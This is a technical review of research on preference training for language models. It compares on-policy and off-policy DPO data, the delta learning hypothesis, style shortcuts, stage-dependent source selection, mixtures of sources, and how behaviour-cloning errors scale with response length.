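To test their account, Pan and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a Llama model that had learned to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) but had received no preference training. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, collected five responses to each, and used a reward model to rank each set of five from worst to best.

Better chosen responses raised scores on AlpacaEval 2 substantially. When the rejected responses were always the worst, improving the chosen ones from low quality to the best available raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%, compared with 12.7% for the starting model. When the chosen responses were always the best, improving the rejected ones from the worst to high quality lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. A smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, produced a similar pattern. However, scores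 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed between 78.6% and 80.8% in all the UltraFeedback runs, so the importance of chosen quality depends on the benchmark.

Improving the chosen response also widens its lead over the rejected one, so the researchers tried to separate the two effects. They compared two datasets that both had an average gap of about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale. The one with better chosen responses produced a win rate of 33.0%, compared with 24.3% for the other. When they kept the better chosen responses but changed the rejected ones to narrow the gap to 1.9 points, the win rate fell only to 31.6%. In these comparisons, each additional point of chosen quality raised the win rate by about four percentage points, while each additional point of gap raised it by less than one.

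These experiments vary quality without controlling for source. A higher tier may contain more responses from particular models, whose style could account for some of the gain. InCo-DPO, another method, balances quality and distribution shift as separate factors.

Pan and colleagues found that replacing some of the dataset's pairs with on-policy data helped. For some prompts, the starting model wrote eight responses, and the reward model compared the best of them with the dataset's chosen response. The winner became the chosen response in a new pair, and the loser became the rejected one. When the original chosen responses were the best available, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2%.

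With medium-quality chosen responses, the same replacements gave scores of 27.7% and 27.4%. Pan and colleagues compare these with a baseline of 25.8%, but that figure appears to come from their run with low-quality chosen responses. The medium-quality run scored 26.7%, so the gain was at most one percentage point.

They conclude that on-policy data add to the benefit of good chosen responses but cannot make up for bad ones. That seems right, but the gain of 4.9 points is larger than any they obtained by changing the quality of the rejected responses. The model's own responses still helped even when there were excellent responses from elsewhere.

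The trained model's own responses may add little if they are used only as the rejected ones. Early in training, DPO gives every pair about the same weight. When the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current model, the downward pushes on them therefore cancel on average, because the model's probabilities must add up to 1. This leaves approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a pull towards the reference model. In Pan and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, and supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. An important difference in ordinary online DPO is that the model's own responses can also be chosen.

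### Learning from the difference between weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that responses from weak models can be useful for improving a stronger one. They hypothesize that a model can improve beyond the quality of both responses in a pair by learning from the difference, or delta, between them. If they are right, the quality of the chosen responses does not set a firm limit on what DPO can achieve.

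Under Pan and colleagues' formula, a model can improve by training on preference pairs from two weaker models. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the model writing the chosen responses is right 30% of the time, the one writing the rejected responses 20%, and the reference model 60%. The ratio π⁺/π⁻ is 1.5 for the right answer and 0.875 for the wrong one. The best policy is then right 72% of the time with β = 1, and 99.7% of the time with β = 0.1. Imitating the chosen responses would instead pull the model down towards 30%.

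The same arithmetic applies to any feature that is more common in the chosen responses, useful or not. Geng and colleagues demonstrated this with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct originally wrote an average of 5.9 per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced the average to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two raised it to 81.1. The model had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading, which nobody would want. Reversing the labels cut the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1, so the difference within the pairs clearly caused the increase.

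A test with ordinary responses gave a smaller but more useful gain. The researchers removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining chosen responses lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the remaining preference pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

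In their main experiment, a small model wrote the chosen response to each prompt, an even smaller model from the same family wrote the rejected one, and no judge scored them. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on about 265,000 such pairs and compared it with the official model, which was trained on Tülu 3's original preference data. The responses in that data came from a pool that included models of around 70 billion parameters, and scoring them with GPT-4o cost about $10,000.

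| Preference data | Average of 11 benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 32.8 |

The 3B Qwen model averaged 57.5 on these benchmarks, about the same as the model it helped to improve, and the 1.5B model averaged only 45.8. Generating the responses with these two models took about 6% of the compute needed for the original data. Model size was a fairly good substitute for a judge, since GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels 80.5% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size-based labels.

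Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Performance rose with the quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training, even though the chosen responses were very good. Both responses became less likely during training, as in the likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues described. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when the rejected response is also much better than anything the trained model would write.

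These results seem to contradict Pan and colleagues, who started from the same Tülu model and found the quality of the chosen responses far more important than the gap. But Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen responses came from a model much weaker than the trained one, although raising quality beyond the trained model's level added little. Some of Pan and colleagues' lower tiers may fall below that level. The two groups also emphasised different measures, and Pan and colleagues saw their largest effects on AlpacaEval 2.

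Training on the weak pairs also made the model less safe, which the main benchmarks did not measure. Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training on the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, compared with 79.1 after training on the original Tülu 3 data. Geng and colleagues note that the 3B model is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the pairs may have trained the model to prefer less safe responses. Other researchers have looked for similar damage from multi-model safety data.

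### How two weak teachers can improve a better student

Geng and colleagues prove that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler setting than a language model. Each input is a random point in d dimensions, and its correct label depends on which side of a boundary through the origin the point is on. A classifier is a direction θ perpendicular to its boundary. Its accuracy is 1 − φ/π, where φ is the angle in radians between θ and the correct direction θ*.

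Two teacher classifiers label every input to improve a third classifier, the student. Training raises the student's probability for the stronger teacher's label and lowers it for the weaker teacher's. When the teachers agree, these changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction θ_c − θ_r, where θ_c and θ_r are the stronger and weaker teachers' directions, each scaled to length 1.

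Part of this movement is towards θ*, because the stronger teacher is closer to it. The rest comes from the teachers' errors. Errors that both teachers share cancel out, which may be an advantage of taking both from one family. But training reinforces errors that the student shares with only the stronger teacher. This is rare if the teachers' errors are random, because in high dimensions they are nearly at right angles to the student's. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs can improve the student when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

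The improvement can be tiny, however. If all the errors in this example are exactly at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. With endless training, the student would end up pointing in the direction θ_c − θ_r, which is only about 57% accurate, worse than either teacher. So the theorem explains how learning from weaker teachers is possible, but not why Tülu's average rose by six points. It does suggest that it's important to know when to stop training, which the Olmo 3 team also found in practice.

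### Recipes that pair a strong model with a weak one

Developers of open models soon adopted the idea and often had a much stronger model write the chosen responses. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose reasoning mode was trained on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. For the mode without extended reasoning, the developers used Tülu 3's preference data. They trained with anchored preference optimization, a variant of DPO that performed better in their internal comparisons.

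Hugging Face reports gains in mathematics, science, coding and other areas but gives no figures for this stage alone. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of its later training guide, reports a gain of 15 to 20 percentage points on instruction-following tests. Performance on long documents fell, partly because the preference data were limited to 24,000 tokens. The developers recovered it by merging the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint.

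*Olmo 3* used the same two Qwen models to write 200,000 pairs for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think. Few open models produced visible reasoning at the time, so it was hard to assemble a varied pool for a judge. The paper compared DPO on these pairs with further supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. Fine-tuning lowered a development version of the 7B model from an average of 70.3 on ten benchmarks to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. DPO raised the model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered its instruction-following score from 79.7 to 75.2.

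The harm from fine-tuning is surprising, since Qwen3-32B itself averaged 83.2 on those benchmarks. The developers suspect that Qwen3-32B's responses were worse than the examples their model had already learned from. If so, a source model with a higher benchmark score is not necessarily a better one to imitate.

DPO on these pairs also prepared the model for on-policy training. In a separate comparison with one run of each version, reinforcement learning on the model's own responses raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9. DPO alone raised it to 72.7, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning reached 74.1.

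For Olmo 3's chat model, the developers combined strong-and-weak pairs with judged pairs from a larger pool of models, and found that each kind added to the other's gains. According to the RLHF Book's *from research to practice* slides, they improved the judged pairs by making sure the pool included weak models and using the worst response as the rejected one.

Those who favour on-policy data can reply that a good final score does not show that a recipe beats on-policy pairs at equal cost. Geng and colleagues compared their weak pairs with data from stronger models, and the Olmo 3 comparisons were with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the closest test, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own responses as the chosen ones and a 3B model's as the rejected ones. This raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, but they did not compare it with training on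 pairs in which the 8B model wrote both responses.

Using other models' responses can take more or less compute than having the trained model write its own. Generating a token takes compute roughly in proportion to a model's size. For responses of equal length, an 8B model would need about 3.6 times as much compute to write both halves of a pair as Geng and colleagues' 3B and 1.5B models did together. For Olmo 3, however, a pair from the 32B and 0.6B models takes about 2.3 times as much compute as two responses from the 7B model itself. Avoiding a judge and reusing the pairs may still make the recipe cheaper overall.

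### When the difference is mostly style

Later studies cast doubt on the idea that models learn mainly from the difference in quality. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), Nemotron-4B wrote both responses to each of 3,500 mathematics problems, and Nemotron-8B trained on the pairs. Every combination of correct and incorrect responses raised the average score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when a wrong answer was ranked above a right one. Correctness therefore accounted for only about one point of the gain, and something else about the pairs or the training produced the rest.

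Pairs from a larger and a smaller model can also do harm. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) gives an example with ZeroSearch, a family of models trained to answer questions by searching. Training on pairs that ranked the 7B model's responses above the 3B model's lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions, by 1.3 points. The researchers suspect the two models had learned different search habits because they trained on tasks of different difficulty.

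*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation, based on the problem that Cui and colleagues had tried to avoid by mixing their source models. When every pair comes from the same strong model and the same weak model, any habit that distinguishes the two also predicts the label. Suppose a feature appears in a fraction p of the chosen responses and q of the rejected ones. Someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen response with accuracy 1/2 + |p − q|/2. If the stronger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weaker one in 30%, the accuracy is 75%, and collecting more pairs does not reduce it.

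To test this, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset designed for OLMo 2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge ranked them. They replaced the responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model, and repeated this with several such pairs. Training on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, from 38.75%. The single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Six other models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, also gained less from the single-pair datasets than from the original data, or got worse.

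The trained models were about 27 percentage points better at ranking the single-pair data, despite their worse benchmark results. This suggests that they had found an easy shortcut. In the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 pairs, the chosen response was longer more than 80% of the time. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length difference, but on one of them a simple classifier using only formatting features separated chosen from rejected mathematics responses with a score of 83%, where 50% is chance. On another source pair, it scored a perfect 100%. The researchers did not remove these features and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

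The finding also conflicts with an experiment by Geng and colleagues, in which training on pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B improved OLMo-2-7B-SFT as much as its original preference data did. The two studies differed in their source models, the models they trained and their settings, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

Curci and colleagues found that a wider variety of source models helped. They drew responses from nine models and used benchmark scores instead of a judge to decide which counted as better. This gave three of the four models they trained a larger average gain than single pairs did. Gemma-2-2B's gain, for example, rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points. The judged dataset still did considerably better. These results show that who wrote the responses can matter even when the chosen ones are good, but they are not evidence for on-policy data, because other models wrote the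 responses in all these datasets.

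## The case that the best source depends on the model and the task

Replacing other models' responses with the model's own can help one model and hurt another. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, by Zetian Sun and colleagues, attributes this to how good the model already is. A weak model gains more from other models' varied responses, while a stronger one gains more from its own. Other researchers have found signs that the better source also depends on the task.

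### Two rounds of training on three models

Sun and colleagues started with three models of different ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and preference training. The version of Zephyr-7B they used had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, as had Phi-2, a smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters.

The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both kinds of pair, so the two kinds did not differ in who judged them. Each model then went through two rounds of DPO, with every combination of sources. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

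| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.59 | 8.12 | 5.81 |
| Off-policy | 27.73 | 20.77 | 5.97 |
| On-policy | 34.04 | 13.70 | 4.21 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.83 | 23.77 | 6.44 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.57 | 33.28 | 4.92 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.36 | 22.22 | 5.73 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.52 | 19.16 | 5.55 |

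In the first round, Llama-3 gained more from its own responses and Zephyr gained more from UltraFeedback's. But once Zephyr had trained on UltraFeedback, the better source for it seemed to change. A second off-policy round added only 3.0 points, while a round on Zephyr's own new responses added 12.5.

The order of training also mattered. With one off-policy round and one on-policy round, Zephyr reached 33.28 when the off-policy round came first and 22.22 when it came second. However, the model's own responses also differed between the two runs, because an improved Zephyr wrote them in the first and the original Zephyr wrote them in the second.

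Phi-2's results are weak evidence either way. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, and if each one counted as a simple win or loss, a score near 6% would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Most of the differences in Phi-2's column are not much larger than that.

### Diverse pairs first, good ones later

Sun and colleagues propose that preference training has two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the model hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences. Its own samples are mostly poor, so it learns little from comparing them, as coverage theory also predicts. Diverse responses from other models expose it to a wider range of what the judge likes and dislikes. In the second stage, preference fine-tuning, the model has roughly learned those preferences and gains more from high-quality responses.

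Sun and colleagues built a third dataset for Zephyr to separate the effects of these properties from the effect of who wrote the responses. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote both responses in every pair. GPT-4 preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's chosen ones in 58.8% of comparisons, after adjusting for length, but the Llama pairs were less diverse. They measured diversity by the difference between the log probabilities that a model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. This difference stayed close to zero during training for the Llama pairs, as it did for on-policy pairs.

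In the first round, UltraFeedback raised Zephyr's score by 12.7 points, Zephyr's own pairs by 5.6, and the Llama pairs by 5.4. After an off-policy round, Zephyr's own pairs added 12.5 points, the Llama pairs 8.6, and more UltraFeedback 3.0.

Good responses from another model helped the untrained Zephyr no more than its own did, so UltraFeedback must have had some other advantage. That advantage may have been diversity, but UltraFeedback's mixed pool of models probably also produces pairs with a wider gap in quality than two samples from Llama, and Geng and colleagues found that such gaps help, up to a point. The diversity measure may also partly reflect length, because longer responses usually have lower log probabilities.

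The second round also doesn't show that Zephyr's own responses helped because they were its own, since PairRM, which labelled the pairs, judged them to be at least as good as Llama's. By then, PairRM preferred Zephyr's responses to UltraFeedback's 66% of the time, and it had preferred Llama's 62% of the time.

### An algorithm for choosing the source

A developer who accepts this account needs to know which stage a model is in. Sun and colleagues estimate it before training:

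1. For each of about 2,000 prompts, sample two responses from the current model and take two from the fixed dataset.
2. Have the preference model compare each of the model's responses with each of the dataset's, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the dataset wins more comparisons, treat the model as being in the first stage and train on the dataset. Otherwise, train on the model's own responses.

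The check costs about 3% as much compute as one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback.

The justification starts from an ideal policy π_G, whose probabilities alone would reproduce the judge's preferences:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(log π_G(y₁ | x) − log π_G(y₂ | x))

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, π_G(y | x) is therefore proportional to exp(reward). The source closer to π_G is supposed to provide better training data. Sun and colleagues measure closeness by how often a source ranks two responses in the same order as the judge. A source ranks one response above another if it is more likely to write the first.

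Nobody can directly calculate the probabilities that the dataset's source gives to responses, because many models wrote the dataset's responses. Sun and colleagues therefore assume that each source gives its own response a higher probability than the other source's. Under this assumption, the current model agrees with the judge exactly when the judge prefers the model's response, and the dataset's source agrees in all other cases, so comparing the two only requires counting how often the judge prefers each source's response. They could check the assumption only for the current model, where it held in 84% to 97% of comparisons.

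The theory has a gap, however, because two policies can agree on every ranking and still differ greatly. One might favour a response by 51 to 49 and the other by 99 to 1. A source can also be close to the ideal policy without being useful for training. If both responses in every pair were excellent, the source would score best on the count, but the model might learn little from comparing them.

### Whether the stages predict results

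Sun and colleagues initially define the first stage as the period when off-policy pairs work better, so that stage can't explain why they do. The algorithm does more than redescribe the results, because it identifies a model's stage before training begins.

They tested it on the three original models and on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B, each from three starting points (untrained, after an off-policy round and after an on-policy round). In 14 of the 15 cases, the algorithm picked the source with the higher score.

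This record is less impressive than it looks. For four of the five models, the better source was the same at every starting point, so only Zephyr shows a change of stage. The two additional models were also very weak, and Pythia never scored above 3%. A cruder rule, to train on the model's own responses if its AlpacaEval score is already above 15%, would have got all 15 cases right. Although such a threshold is easy to find after seeing the results, these data can't distinguish a two-stage process from the simpler idea that better models write better training data for themselves.

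The algorithm's one mistake in these tests shows how much it depends on the judge. After an on-policy round, Zephyr's responses won 58% of PairRM's comparisons with UltraFeedback's, so the algorithm recommended another on-policy round. That added 5.5 points, but an off-policy round added 8.5. When Sun and colleagues used the AlpacaEval method, which relies on GPT-4, to compare the responses, Zephyr's won only 46%, so a different judge might have put the model in the other stage.

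The Llama-written pairs create a harder problem. PairRM preferred Llama's responses to UltraFeedback's 62% of the time, but it preferred the untrained Zephyr's responses to UltraFeedback's only 40% of the time. The algorithm would almost certainly have recommended Llama's pairs over Zephyr's own, yet the two produced nearly identical scores, 13.53 and 13.70. The algorithm measures which source is better, but according to the theory, a model in the first stage needs diversity.

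Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the stage depends on the dataset and the judge as well as the model, so the same model can be in the first stage relative to one dataset and the second relative to another. This limits what their results imply for newer models. Most current models would probably beat UltraFeedback's responses, which date from 2023, but might still lose to responses from a stronger current model.

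Results with another training method, SLiC-HF, mostly followed the same pattern, except that Llama-3's score fell from 28.88 to 12.66 in an on-policy round that the algorithm had recommended. Sun and colleagues suggest that the difference between SLiC-HF and DPO may explain the drop.

With only one benchmark, it is unclear what the models learned. One AlpacaEval prompt asks for a word to complete the sentence "She was wearing a ____ dress." The untrained Zephyr answered "Red". The highest-scoring Zephyr, trained first on UltraFeedback and then on its own responses, listed ten kinds of dress, described each one and offered further help. On average, its responses were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The length-controlled score adjusts for length, but some of the improvement may still come from style. A mathematics or coding benchmark would have helped to settle this.

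### Right answers and matters of taste

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, looked for differences between tasks instead of models. Earlier comparisons had found that on-policy training helped most on school mathematics and least on general chat. Li and Khashabi therefore hypothesized that a model's own responses help mainly on tasks with right or wrong answers, and that the source matters little for open-ended requests.

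Many earlier comparisons changed the training algorithm along with the data, for example by testing PPO against DPO. Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout, with the same settings and number of pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tülu-3-8B-SFT on prompts from UltraFeedback. The off-policy pairs used the dataset's responses, and the on-policy pairs used responses that the starting model wrote before training. A 27-billion-parameter reward model labelled both sets.

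They then divided AlpacaEval 2 by topic. For Llama, on-policy pairs gave a win rate 5.7 points higher than off-policy pairs on mathematics and 7.0 points higher on coding. Off-policy pairs did better by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 points on personal recommendations. The advantage of on-policy data did not grow with response length, so length alone does not explain the pattern.

The best source plausibly depends on the task because tasks differ in how many good answers they have. For a mathematics problem, which has one answer, the model's own attempts show where it goes wrong. A varied pool of models is more useful for a story request, which has many good answers, because it can supply kinds of story that the model would rarely write itself.

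But the evidence is weak. The 805 prompts fall into 16 categories, averaging about 50 each. With 50 prompts, a win rate of 27% has a standard error of about six points, as large as the differences. Comparing both models on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to make a three-point difference convincing. AlpacaEval's judge also only picks the better response, without checking whether a calculation is correct.

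### What a mixture adds

Li and Khashabi's remedy is to draw training data from both sources with equal probability, while keeping the total number of pairs the same. They tested this on UltraFeedback and on HelpSteer2, whose responses come mostly from other models, with some from people. The comparison included HyPO, Song and colleagues' method of adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, and DPO-Mix-P, which samples from blends of the current and the starting model. These are the length-controlled win rates:

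| Method | Tülu, UltraFeedback | Tülu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 8.52 | 8.52 | 24.36 | 24.36 |
| Off-policy DPO | 14.23 | 14.74 | 27.87 | 24.81 |
| On-policy DPO | 15.17 | 15.26 | 27.28 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 18.19 | 27.91 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 17.75 | 27.79 | 27.11 |
| Equal mixture | 20.64 | 21.11 | 29.41 | 29.12 |

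The mixture won in all four settings. The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 6.03 points over a single source, but that matches the average for the two Tülu columns alone. The average across all four columns is about 4.5 points. For Llama on UltraFeedback, the mixture beat the better single source by only 1.5 points. That isn't much more than the benchmark's noise, since *Olmo 3* reports an average standard deviation of about 1.2 points across repeated AlpacaEval runs of the same models.

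The mixture also had the highest average score on eight other benchmarks, by about one point in most settings. Part of this lead came from avoiding a drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After training on UltraFeedback, Tülu's MMLU score fell from 63.7 to 58.8 with off-policy pairs and to 58.7 with on-policy pairs, but only to 63.6 with the mixture.

Complementary tasks can't easily explain all of these gains. If each source helped only with its own kind of task, a mix with half as much data from each should score near the two single-source results, or slightly above them if half the data gave most of the benefit. That could explain Llama's small gain on UltraFeedback. But Tülu scored more than five points higher with the mix than with either source alone, so it must have learned something from the two kinds of pair together that it didn't learn from either one separately.

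To test whether greater variety was the explanation, Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama's own responses more varied. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 3 lowered the win rate from 26.9% to 26.2%, and prompting the model for responses unlike its previous ones lowered it to 21.4%. The reward model gave these more varied responses lower scores, so variety is not enough if it lowers quality. This doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues, who would probably place such a model in their second stage, where quality matters more.

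When Li and Khashabi varied the proportions of on-policy data and other models' responses, an equal split worked best for both models. The best proportion may depend on how good the other models' responses are, since Pan and colleagues got most of their benefit from replacing only a tenth of their pairs. Li and Khashabi also found a benefit from keeping only the 40% of UltraFeedback's pairs with the highest total reward and mixing them with an equal amount of on-policy data. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a similar benefit from selecting pairs across public datasets. Its mixture, UltraMix, was smaller than some of the individual datasets and still outperformed them.

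The two studies disagree about Llama. Sun and colleagues found its own responses much more useful than UltraFeedback's, whereas Li and Khashabi found them about equally useful. The experiments used different versions of Llama and different judges. Sun and colleagues also set β to 0.01 instead of 0.1, which let the model move much further from its starting point. The best source therefore seems to depend on the training settings too. Li and Khashabi warn that better settings might have changed their comparison.

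### Using one source after the other

Large training projects often use the sources in sequence, as Zephyr's best run did. *Olmo 3* gives scores for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage, and they partly fit the idea that different sources help with different tasks. DPO on pairs from two Qwen models raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 69.1 to 78.6 but lowered its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 37.0 to 34.4. Reinforcement learning on the model's own responses then raised the IFBench score to 47.6, and a much longer run raised it to 68.1. Over the same two steps, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 74.2 and then back to 69.1.

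The reward may explain this better than the source of the responses, because the reinforcement learning stage directly rewarded the model for following precise instructions. When the developers trained a 7B model on instruction-following prompts alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its instruction-following score rose. When they added other kinds of prompt, including chat prompts where a language model judged the responses, its AlpacaEval score stayed high, even though the model wrote its own responses in both cases.

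The same project offers some support for training on other models' responses first. After DPO, the model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts, as one would expect if this stage broadens what the model can do. Reinforcement learning then has more correct solutions to reward. But the advantage didn't always last. On OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that the reinforcement learning targeted directly, the 7B model finished with about the same score with or without DPO. On AlpacaEval, which reinforcement learning did not improve, the model trained with DPO kept its lead.

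## Do errors grow with the length of a response?

If a model drifts further from its training data with every token it writes, training on preference pairs from other models should do the most harm in long answers and long agent runs. Better source models would not prevent this, because the drift would come from the model's own text. If errors do not build up this way, the source of the responses matters mainly for other reasons, such as coverage and quality.

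### When one mistake costs the rest of the run

Under the classical bound of Ross and Bagnell, a cloned policy that errs at rate e on the expert's states can lose up to H²e more than the expert over H steps. The earlier worked sum reached quadratic growth by assuming that mistakes are permanent, but that assumption isn't necessary. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts a sequence from its own previous output. The expected number of errors is H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(H+1))/(4e) + 1/2. This formula fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which each mistake flips all later outputs until another mistake flips them back. With e = 0.001, the expected number of errors is about 4.7 in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000 steps, which is about 60 times as many errors in a sequence ten times as long.

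Asking the expert for help during the learner's own runs lowers the bound only if the expert could recover from a single mistake. The proof by Ross and colleagues shows why. It starts with a run in which the expert takes every step, then lets the learner take the first step, then the first two, and so on until the learner takes all H. Each change gives the learner one more action before the expert finishes the run, so it adds to the expected loss at most u times the chance that the learner errs at that step. Here u is again the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The H changes add up to DAgger's bound of uHe, where e is the error rate on the states the learner reaches.

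### Why behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth

The classical bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead ask how much worse than the expert a learner performs after training on n complete expert runs. Their learner minimises log loss, the usual objective for next-token prediction, which is minus the log of the probability the learner gives to the expert's action. They assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. For their best results, they also assume that it uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does.

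Suppose first that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Let N be the number of policies in the class and R the largest total reward a run can earn. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most 8R·log(2N/δ)/n. The length of the run does not appear in this formula, although it can affect R and N.

Rewards are sparse if R stays fixed as runs get longer, for example when a judge gives one mark to the final answer. They are dense if every step can earn up to 1, so that R = H. Leaving out constants and the δ term, the bounds are:

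| | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rewards | R·log N / n | H·R·log N / n |
| Dense rewards | H·log N / n | H²·log N / n |

In the right-hand column, N is the number of policies available at each step. Quadratic growth therefore remains only when rewards are dense and the learner has to learn every step separately.

For a class of a million policies, 10,000 expert runs and δ = 0.05, the full formula with R = 1 gives a shortfall of at most 0.014, however long the runs are. With dense rewards, the limit rises to 1.4 for runs of 100 steps and 14 for runs of 1,000, which in both cases is 1.4% of the maximum reward.

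The argument works by counting whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in 1% of the expert's runs. The chance that 1,000 expert runs contain no disagreement is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. So a policy that fits enough runs perfectly will rarely disagree with the expert in a new run.

The learner's errors also cannot be confined to states that the expert never visits. Until their first disagreement, the learner and the expert pass through the same states, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever is acting. Each run with a disagreement loses at most R. The classical argument combines errors concentrated in a few runs, which training data can easily miss, with errors spread thinly over many runs, which do the most damage. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, a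 learner cannot have both problems at once.

They also prove that, for dense rewards, no method can beat a shortfall of order H/n on every problem, even if it can question the expert during the learner's runs and every mistake is easy to correct. Interaction can still help on particular problems. One of their examples has only two steps. The expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A learner with access to the expert can learn the correction instead of the first action, while one with only recorded runs must learn the first action. As in the sentence about orbits, the benefit comes from learning what to do after a mistake and does not depend on length.

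### When the expert acts at random

Language models normally sample tokens, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. An imitator therefore has to learn probabilities, and a single run is no longer enough to rule out a wrong policy. For random experts, Foster and colleagues' worst-case bound is about R·√(log N/n) for sparse rewards and H·√(log N/n) for dense ones, again with shared parameters. Halving the shortfall now takes about four times as many runs, instead of twice as many.

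Foster and colleagues prove that, with dense rewards, some problems require a number of runs proportional to H² to keep the total shortfall below a fixed amount. For a fixed number of runs, though, the shortfall still grows only in proportion to H. The H² requirement also applies to methods that question the expert during training, so it gives no general reason to prefer them.

The number of runs required drops to a number proportional to the length H if no single action can raise or lower the expected total reward by more than a constant. With sparse rewards, the bound does not depend on length. This case is the closest to ordinary preference evaluation, where a judge gives one verdict on a whole response.

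### Experiments with longer tasks

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues collected runs from expert neural networks on tasks of adjustable length and trained imitators on fixed numbers of those runs. Each imitator had the same architecture as its expert but new random weights, so it could in principle represent the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average was at most 1 at any task length.

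In Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, the imitator's shortfall barely changed as runs grew from 50 to 500 steps. In the Atari game Beamrider, it shrank slightly. Because of the scaling, a flat result means that the total loss of reward grows in proportion to length. Longer runs also contain more examples, which may explain the improvement in Beamrider. In both tasks, the researchers removed the randomness from the expert's actions when collecting the data, so these experiments test the more favourable theorem.

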